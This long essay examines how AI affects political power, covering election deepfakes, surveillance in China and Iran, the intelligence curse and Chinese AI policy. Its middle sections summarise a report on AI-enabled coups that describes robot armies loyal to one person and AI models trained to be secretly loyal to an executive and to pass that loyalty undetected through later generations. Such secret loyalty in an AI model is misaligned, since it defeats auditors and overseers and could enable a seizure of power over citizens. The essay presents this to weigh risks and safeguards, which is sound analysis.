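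The clearest punishment for an American election deepfake was a fine, under an older law, for falsifying a caller's number. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent New Hampshire voters automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges.

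Only about a quarter of the AI ads that the Wesleyan project found in the 2026 campaign disclosed their use of AI, according to *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, an editorial in the Jewish Exponent. This suggests that the patchwork of state laws has not made disclosure normal. It does not show how many campaigns broke the law, because many of the ads without disclosures may have been legal where they ran.

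### Foreign chatbots

Governments have also restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia, Taiwan, and several American states and federal agencies banned it from government devices. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

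These measures mostly addressed data and security. A ban on official devices keeps state secrets off Chinese servers, but citizens can still ask the chatbot about Taiwan and get answers that reflect the political tests Chinese law imposes. Wang (2026), in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models*, argues that governments and commentators have paid far too little attention to how the spread of these models could affect the information people receive. Blocking an app would not resolve that concern, because other companies can build products on the open-weight versions. However, there is no good evidence yet that using a Chinese model changes people's political views.

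### American retreat

While other governments added rules, the United States closed or cut back several offices that tracked foreign influence. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department shut the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the centre had silenced Americans. Later that year the director of national intelligence cut back the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

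Election specialists expected the loss of security programmes to make the 2026 midterms harder to protect, according to WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025). That prediction is hard to test, because a government that stops looking for foreign operations will find fewer of them. Companies and volunteers now do more of the work of finding them. OpenAI began investigating the fake Dr Godsin after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from activists who track Wagner. Companies can ban accounts but cannot arrest anyone or expel diplomats, and they decide for themselves which findings to publish.

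### The risk of silencing critics

Rubio's complaint is a version of the main objection to all these measures, that a power to suppress deception is also a power to suppress criticism. In China, the clearest example, the regulator that enforces the labelling rule also censors political speech, and the state runs covert campaigns against its critics abroad. Kohls's case shows that the problem exists in democracies too, since a law against deceptive videos of politicians was applied to a man who was mocking one. Suppression may also undermine the stability that censors are trying to protect, because Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people who know the authorities are manipulating what they read may lose trust in institutions.

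The case for regulation is that readers can't identify false material themselves. Participants in the Oxford experiments could not tell when a persuader was feeding them false claims. A candidate who appears in a forged video two days before a vote has no time to correct it, and genuine recordings become easier to deny once everyone knows forgeries are common. The Jewish Exponent editorial treats this problem as serious but opposes bans. It proposes narrow disclosure rules for altered depictions of real candidates, with fast procedures for correcting false material before an election.

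That limit is sensible because a court can decide whether a candidate really said the words in a video without deciding whose politics are right. A general ban on false or destabilising content gives officials much more discretion, and is most dangerous where those officials answer to the incumbent. Enforcing rules against fake accounts and hidden payments takes even less judgement about what anyone said. Those rules would also have covered most of what the intelligence reports alleged in Romania, where the organisers hardly needed AI.

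## Does AI free rulers from depending on soldiers, officials and taxpayers?

A government that has lost public support, whether through unemployment, propaganda or its own mistakes, can survive as long as soldiers follow orders, officials do their jobs and people pay taxes, but any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, a ruler would have less to fear from an angry population, but a plotter who gained control of the same AI would also need fewer helpers.

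### Why rulers need other people

The best-known theory of this dependence comes from *The logic of political survival* (2003), a book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists. They call the people with an institutional say in choosing a leader the *selectorate*. In a democracy these are the voters, and in Saudi Arabia, an example from Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, they are the royal family. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

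Leaders spend tax revenue to keep that coalition loyal. A leader who needs millions of supporters can't afford to buy each of them off, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts. A leader who needs only a few hundred generals and officials can give them money and monopolies instead. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, the same four researchers argue that leaders with larger coalitions should therefore put more effort into effective public policy. Autocrats can govern badly and still keep power. They stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, according to the Independent Institute's review of the book.

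Selectorate theory fits some dictatorships badly. The article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in countries where no formal institutions decide who takes over. But dictators in those countries still need people to guard the palace.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers and police can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, and individuals can ignore orders. Officials have some discretion over how they apply the law. Even basic tax collection relies on most people paying voluntarily. If obedient drones replaced soldiers and software issued arrest warrants, a ruler would no longer have to worry about those soldiers deserting or the officials who issue warrants warning suspects. The ruler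 could then drop any policy whose main purpose was to keep people cooperating.

It is unclear whether AI armies would make coups more common. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that an AI army would help plotters because fewer people would have to go along with its actions. But it could also help whoever already holds command, because its controllers could write permissions into code instead of relying on social norms. They leave open which effect would be larger.

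### Three routes to a coup

Mature democracies rarely experience military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove that protection. It assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond the systems available at the time, though many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

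A head of state could use an army of machines openly loyal to one person. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup. Such a coup would require widely deployed machines that can fight without human soldiers, and a command structure that favours one person. It wouldn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

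Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law, and dividing control so that no single person commands enough machines to take over. Several officials might have to approve large operations, or different officers might each control a small group of weapons. A remote off-switch, built separately from the AI, would provide a last defence. More tentatively, Forethought suggests using only human soldiers against domestic uprisings.

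Current military AI follows instructions and leaves legal questions to its operators. To prevent a coup, it would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was lawful, and armies may not trust a machine to make that judgement. Someone would also have to decide how the machines should interpret the law in a constitutional crisis. If they all deferred to one committee, that committee could use them to stage a coup.

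The loyalty could also be secret. The report considers the most likely culprit to be the chief executive of a leading AI company, who could replace human developers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army bought weapons that would switch sides on the executive's command. This would require AI that can do most of the development work, few people overseeing it, and auditors who miss the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built models with hidden aims, but in 2025 these aims were concealed in basic ways and were easy to discover. Hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent system would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

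Forethought proposes guarding against secret loyalties through independent audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data. Several people should review all the code, and separate teams should control different stages of development. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later tampering. Armies should also buy from several suppliers whose products rely on different companies' AI, because buying drones from two manufacturers offers little protection if both used the same AI to design them.

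Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to hack an army's machines, build weapons in secret, or find legal ways to dismantle the limits on their power. In one scenario, officers hack the advice system that most of the military relies on and make it report that a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so soldiers who believed the report might not resist. This route requires a large lead over rival developers, and only a few people within the leading project can have access to the AI. It doesn't require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons, unless the plan is to hack them.

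The report recommends that employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties be able to use the most capable systems, or at least monitor their use. It also recommends that companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, and that governments avoid merging AI development into a single project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly argues for spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

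A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their access, and that many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity came up. This reply is fairly convincing for a country with independent courts and rival parties, but much less so for an autocracy where the ruler appoints the auditors. Forethought's report analyses safeguards only in democracies. Its scenarios show how such a coup could work but don't establish how likely one is.

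### Living off AI as other states live off oil

Drago and Laine argue that governments invest in ordinary people because productive workers pay more tax and because citizens can vote a government out or threaten to revolt. If AI did nearly all the work, education would no longer raise much revenue, so governments would have less reason to pay for it. They call this the intelligence curse, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

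The sources of a government's revenue affect its citizens' bargaining power. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on workers. If every worker refuses to pay, it loses 80 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose taxes on AI companies grow until workers supply only 20 of the 100 units. The same strike would then cost the government 20 per cent. If its police and army cost 30 units, it could not pay them in full during the first strike, but it could during the second, with 50 units left over.

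This can happen without workers becoming poorer. If AI raised total revenue to 400 units while workers still paid 80, their share would also be 20 per cent. The example leaves out other ways workers could exert pressure, such as voting or blocking roads. In the example, workers' leverage passes to the AI companies that pay the rest of the revenue, because they could threaten to withhold it.

Rich countries are a long way from this position. In 2022, taxes on companies of every kind supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the pattern in Saudi Arabia, where the government gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

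Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these countries may differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that countries did not tend to become more autocratic as they relied more on resources. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured income that foreign companies had kept.

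If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to a foreign company's software may be unable to tax that company. It would then lose its old revenue without gaining a new source, which would weaken it rather than free it from depending on taxpayers.

Institutions also matter. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

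Autocracies that live off resource income also differ in how much of it they share with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, who compare the two countries, argue that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to share the wealth.

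Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse but doubt that many countries could copy it, because Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. They also think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its economy, army and bureaucracy. They expect an autocrat with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat and therefore have little need to buy off a population that might revolt.

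The evidence from oil gives more reason to worry about autocracies that come to depend on AI for revenue than about established democracies. No oil state has stopped needing soldiers and officials, so this evidence can't show what a government would do if it needed neither them nor taxpayers.

### Losing control without a plot

Citizens could lose influence over the state even if nobody intended it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how decisions that each seem sensible could lead to this. An agency automates its casework because software is cheaper and more consistent than staff. An army buys autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but votes and protests would count for less as the government needed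 fewer people.

Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for human work may give governments even more reason to serve their citizens than voting does. They draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states developed more responsive institutions because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. People have rarely noticed this source of influence because every state so far has relied on its citizens.

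Unlike a coup, which gives somebody the power that others lose, gradual disempowerment could leave even the rulers without power, because AI systems would be making decisions that no minister fully understood. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. They expect it to be hard to stop because each loss of influence makes the next one easier. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

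Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account has society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because all its feedback loops make matters worse. People would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it. In 1830, for example, farm labourers smashed threshing machines rather than wait for their incomes to disappear.

This criticism of the forecast is fair, but it does not refute the mechanism. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance would become less effective as the state depended less on people. Opponents would therefore have to act early, when the losses were still small and harder to see than the improvements in public services.

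### Robots, engineers and rivals

Advanced AI cannot replace soldiers until it can do physical work reliably. Drago and Laine concede that robotics looks further off than AI that can match people at office work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. But matching people at every physical task would take significant technical progress, so officials are likely to lose their bargaining power well before soldiers do. Forethought's report argues that even partial automation would increase the danger, because a head of state with an ordinary army could still use AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and replace uncooperative civil servants.

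A single flaw could also cause thousands of robots that run the same software to stop working or be turned against the ruler at once, whereas soldiers rarely all desert together. Forethought treats this as an opportunity for plotters, but it is equally a reason for a ruler who cares about regime security to keep some human soldiers.

A ruler with a robot army would still depend on the people who maintain it, update its software and supply its chips. Coalition theory suggests that this could be risky, because supporters tend to stay loyal when the leader can easily replace them from a large pool of candidates. Few people can build frontier AI, so they would be harder to replace than conscripts. The ruler's coalition would be smaller, but each member might be able to demand more. Most governments would also depend on foreign companies for chips or models.

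Forethought argues that AI could eventually replace the engineers too, once it is good enough at AI research. That would remove the engineers' power to refuse, but it would leave the ruler with no independent way to check whether the AI was secretly loyal to someone else. The ruler would have to trust the AI completely, and Forethought's own account of secret loyalties shows why that would be risky.

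Rivals with similar AI could also limit what a plotter can do. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous than several equal ones, but argues that executives and officials could abuse their positions in either case. Even a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development, because the gap in capability would grow very large.

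Experts disagree on that last point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one group who expect the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else, and another who expect AI to take over many jobs without giving anyone overwhelming military superiority. If the second group is right, exclusive access to advanced AI is a much weaker route to power. An obedient robot army would still be dangerous, because it would give a government force that its citizens lack, even if they all had chatbots as good as the government's.

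A ruler may be most at risk partway through replacing people with machines. Officers who expect to lose their jobs would still have weapons and troops, and the ruler could not credibly promise to treat them well once they were no longer needed. This commitment problem would give the officers a reason to move against the ruler early. Jedlička argues more broadly that the expectation of advanced AI may cause serious disruption before the technology arrives. A ruler who saw the danger might automate slowly or in secret, and pay the officers generously in the meantime.

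## Does AI make authoritarian rule more secure?

Autocrats still depend on soldiers and police, so they are safest when they never have to order them to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance might help them avoid giving that order. Cameras can identify the people at a protest, and software can search millions of messages for signs of the next one. If this works, AI makes a regime more secure by helping it stop opposition while it is still small. Critics reply that the software makes too many mistakes and is trained on data from people who are too frightened to say what they think.

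### Police purchases and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police in China buy facial recognition after protests, and that it appears to reduce later unrest. The four economists took their record of unrest from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news reports worldwide. It listed 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as calls for a boycott) in China between 2014 and 2020. The economists also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from a facial-recognition company. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

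Chinese censorship could distort counts of unrest based on news reports. Beraja and colleagues respond that censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, and that the news-based counts are very similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

Police in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) bought more AI after unrest there increased. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs.

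It is harder to establish whether the AI worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that angers them. The researchers used an algorithm to find the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, mostly on days when people were already protesting somewhere else in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already accumulated more AI.

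Police AI reduced the unrest that followed good protest weather. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same improvement raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras, while cameras alone made no difference.

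Although the weather is random, the amount of AI the police have is not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have been better governed or may have repressed people more in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested the first possibility by looking at facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, and found that it had no clear effect on unrest. They tested the second by controlling for police hiring, which hardly changed the result. These checks make the rival explanations less likely, but they cannot rule out every difference between prefectures. The estimate is also imprecise. The simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the estimate meets it when the researchers control for local population.

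The purchases helped the companies too. Two years after winning its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to be harmed. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other, because government spending on repression funds better AI, which makes repression more effective.

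They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their results concern local unrest, much of it minor, and a prefecture with fewer protests may still have many people who would join a national uprising. The data also end before large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came into wide use.

### Surveillance exports

Studies of other countries find that surveillance technology is associated with more repression, mainly where democracy is already weak or absent. In an article published by interest.co.nz, the same economists report that countries that import Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tend to have less fair, less peaceful and less credible elections afterwards. The pattern is similar but less certain for American surveillance AI, and it does not appear in mature democracies. The economists think that governments seeking more control both buy the technology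 and weaken the institutions that constrain them. They do not say that the imports damaged the elections.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), a study of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, makes a stronger claim about cause. It uses records from other countries to estimate what would have happened in each country that received Huawei technology if it had not, then compares that estimate with what did happen. In autocracies, the technology made it easier for governments to monitor people online, filter or shut down the internet, and punish people for what they had posted. The study found no effect in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws and institutions that can enforce them.

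Huawei sells network equipment as well as AI, so the finding is not about AI alone. Neither study measures whether rulers who bought the technology stayed in power longer, and a government can repress more people without becoming more secure. It is also unclear how well the systems work. The researcher Steven Feldstein says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that security agencies often fail to share data with one another, which makes it hard to tell what their supposedly advanced AI can do.

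### The calibration dilemma

A system for finding opponents must give each person some kind of risk score, and someone must decide what score leads to action. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

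Active opponents are rare, so even an accurate test for them would mostly flag people who are not active opponents. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are plotting against the government, and that a test correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 99 of the 100 plotters, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about 1 in 100 of the 10,098 people flagged would be a plotter. In a country the size of China, the same test would wrongly flag about 14 million people.

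Raising the threshold shortens the list but misses more plotters. If a higher threshold flagged 0.1% of innocent people and caught only 60 of the 100 plotters, the list would contain 60 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. The police could work through it much more easily, but the other 40 plotters would remain free.

A better test can reduce both kinds of error at once, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that better AI can only trade one for the other, however much processing power is available. A test that was right 99.99% of the time would catch nearly all the plotters and wrongly flag about 100 other people, so about half the people on the list would be plotters.

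A second check can achieve nearly the same thing without a better test. Suppose another system, also right 99% of the time, examines everyone on the first list, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's. It keeps 98 of the 99 plotters but only about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, so about half of those left are plotters. A third independent check would leave 97 plotters and one innocent person.

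Errors are rarely independent, however. A lawyer who defends activists will have their numbers in her phone, and any two systems that read her phone records are likely to suspect her. If the second system cleared half of the innocent people on the first list, about 5,000 would remain alongside the 98 plotters, and only 1 in 52 of the people still flagged would be a plotter. A language model could read ten thousand files overnight, but it would be reading the same records that misled the first system. A check is much more useful if it draws on different information, such as an interview or an informant's report. That takes people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checks create a backlog, which undoes the speed the government bought AI for.

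How much a false alarm hurts a government also depends on how the government responds. If police arrest everyone on the list, they give thousands of innocent families a grievance, but if they only monitor those people's messages more closely, most of them will never know. A careful autocrat could respond mildly to a doubtful score and save arrests for confirmed cases. The calibration dilemma is therefore worst for a government that acts on scores automatically and in ways people notice.

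### Known people and unknown opponents

Police who have an activist's photograph can use a camera network to find that person, and an officer can catch a false match by checking an identity card. When a system tries to predict which unknown citizens will become activists, police have nothing to check its predictions against until somebody acts.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying protesters but think it is far less reliable for predicting protest. In 2019, for example, surveillance in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a solo demonstration. The system only had to work out who he was after he had protested publicly, without predicting that he would. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court.

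The Chinese results could come entirely from this kind of tracking. Beraja and colleagues say that local governments appear to use facial recognition to identify new faces at protests, follow people they already suspect and discourage others from joining. These uses could reduce unrest even if the police were very bad at predicting it. So the study and the calibration dilemma are compatible, since they mostly concern different uses of AI.

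Organisers are most exposed to tracking, because a movement needs some of them to meet repeatedly. Carrozza and colleagues think surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Xinjiang is also a difficult case for the calibration dilemma, because a government that treats an entire minority as suspect may not care how many of its members it wrongly flags, provided the majority does not object.

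### How repression spoils the data

Censors want to remove sensitive posts before they spread, and AI can help only if it recognises them. It learns to do so from earlier posts that someone has marked as sensitive or harmless. In a repressive country, many people never write sensitive posts, so the AI has few examples to learn from, and it can learn less about what people think as repression increases. The political scientist Eddie Yang named this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

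In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, to test a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score how politically sensitive posts were. The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. That is the worst time for it to fail, because people suddenly write things they had previously kept to themselves. Giving the AI more Chinese posts barely helped, because those posts were also missing what people had kept to themselves. It improved significantly when it also learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*.

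Uncensored foreign posts are therefore only a partial way out of the dilemma. People who live abroad write differently and about different things, and users in China keep inventing puns and homophones to evade the censors, as a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains. But developers usually train large language models on text from around the world, so these models start with much of the foreign material that Yang had to add. They may also be better at working out an unfamiliar pun. Yang nevertheless argues, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, that changes to algorithms, computing power or the quantity of data will not be enough. His Weibo experiment supports his claim about the quantity of data, but it does not show how a current language model would perform in a crisis.

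The Chinese government already uses such models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance, according to *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI. Automated censorship can be useful even when it doesn't match human judgement. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper called *AI-tocracy*, found that a Chinese censorship system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was in profiling large numbers of users and sorting information. A system that misreads a new joke may still identify the users who tend to start trouble, so the task is again to track known people.

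### Rulers who believe their own numbers

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that concentrating information in one place had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI could make it a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion*, arguing that officials in an autocracy adjust any figure that affects their careers, so an AI system trained on those figures will also learn the falsehoods in them.

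The error can then grow. Suppose a county official hides a series of strikes to protect a promotion. An AI system that ranks counties by risk of unrest puts this one near the bottom, so the central government sends its inspectors elsewhere. The next strike then goes unrecorded, and the county's ranking falls further. In a democracy, a newspaper or an opposition politician might expose the mistake. Farrell and colleagues expect such feedback loops to be worse in autocracies, where fewer people can safely criticise the results.

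Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", and they remain mostly untested. Yang's experiment supports a closely related argument about censorship, but it does not show that AI has misled a ruler into a bad decision. AI also need not make rulers more ignorant. Camera footage, phone records and payment data can reach the capital without passing through a county official's report, so they might help the central government catch officials who lie, though this would depend largely on who controls the equipment.

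Fear also hides discontent from the ruler. People censor themselves when they believe the government may be watching, whether or not it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. The bluff takes few resources and can be effective. But when citizens pretend to be loyal, the ruler can't tell how many would join a revolt. Farrell gives the examples of East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where widespread anger broke out in ways the authorities had not expected. Autocracies have long tried to measure discontent without letting people see how common it is, for instance by running opinion polls whose results only officials can see.

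AI could therefore make small protests less common and large ones more surprising. Beraja and colleagues' method would detect a drop in small protests, but not whether large ones had become more surprising, because national uprisings are too rare to appear in a few years of quarterly data.

### China's Health Code and the protests of 2022

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones. The colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard the system as an example of the calibration dilemma. Chinese authorities set it to catch as many infections as possible, so it also sent people into quarantine by mistake, often without a clear explanation or a workable appeal.

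In 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks planned to travel to Henan province to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red. A protest over the frozen accounts still took place that July. The officials' use of the codes is strong evidence that officials will use a digital control system for purposes it was not meant for. We can learn little from it about whether AI can predict dissent, because the officials already knew who the depositors were.

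Protests against lockdowns spread to several cities in November. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any words to censor. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, and it also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening, sudden loosening and renewed repression "threshold whiplash".

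The protests show that extensive surveillance does not always prevent people from mobilising when they share a grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian blame the rigidity of digital control for producing that grievance. But people were angry about lockdowns, which a government could also enforce with paper passes and guards, and economic strain gave Beijing another reason to retreat. The Health Code assessed people's risk of infection, not their loyalty, so its failures are weak evidence about systems designed to find opponents. A single reversal also cannot establish that such governments go through repeated cycles. The Communist Party stayed in power, and nobody knows how much larger the protests would have been if people had not feared the cameras.

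### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the Iranian government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the hijab law. Women continued to defy the law in public. In January 2026, millions joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. They write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

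In such an uprising, opponents are no longer rare, and the difficulty is that there are too many to arrest. Suppose that 200,000 people in a city of 1,000,000 oppose the government. The test that was right 99% of the time would now correctly flag 198,000 opponents and wrongly flag 8,000 other people, so 96% of the people flagged would be opponents. But no police force could arrest 198,000 people in a city of that size. Better identification would help the government punish people later, but to stop the uprising it would still need enough men willing to shoot.

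Iran is therefore good evidence that AI cameras cannot prevent a mass uprising by themselves, and that a government which has them may still depend on violence to survive. It is not evidence that surveillance is useless to autocrats, because the government had installed these cameras to enforce a dress code rather than to predict a revolt, and we cannot know what would have happened without them. The protests might have started earlier, or had better-organised leaders, if activists had been able to meet unobserved.

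## How do China and other authoritarian governments weigh AI's gains against the risk to their rule?

Chatbots are more awkward for an autocrat than camera networks because they give information to anyone who asks, rather than to the police. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Chinese government wants AI to spread much further, but it does not want users to get frank answers about the Communist Party.

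China's government publishes a lot about AI. Its official texts are good evidence of what it has told officials and companies to do, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe. Researchers can compare some of these texts with behaviour, for example by asking Chinese models political questions, but they mostly have to infer the leaders' motives.

### What Beijing wants

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set out the main aims for AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance, nationwide mobilisation of resources and a focus on practical applications. Self-reliance mainly means independence from the United States, which restricts China's access to advanced chips.

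The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 applies these aims to most of the economy and the state. *2026*, a post on Cowhig's blog of translations from Chinese, describes it as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme (Cowhig, 2026). The initiative covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government part includes city management, disaster response, law enforcement and control of the internet, so AI is meant to increase state capacity as well as growth. The target is for more than 70% of relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

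Chinese officials usually discuss military AI as something other countries are doing. American analysts are blunter about China's aims. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Party treats advanced AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. This is an inference, and CNAS regards Chinese AI as a threat, but China's official plans are consistent with much of it.

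### Chen Yixin's six risks

The fullest official account of what Beijing fears from AI is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its title, in Cowhig's translation, calls for both a "strong security barrier" around AI and the orderly development of the technology.

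Chen begins with AI's benefits. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". He then lists six risks, which a Taiwanese report, UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, quotes at length in Chinese.

The first is to political security. Chen writes that hostile forces and people with ulterior motives are using deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply and stir up antagonism. He says this directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.

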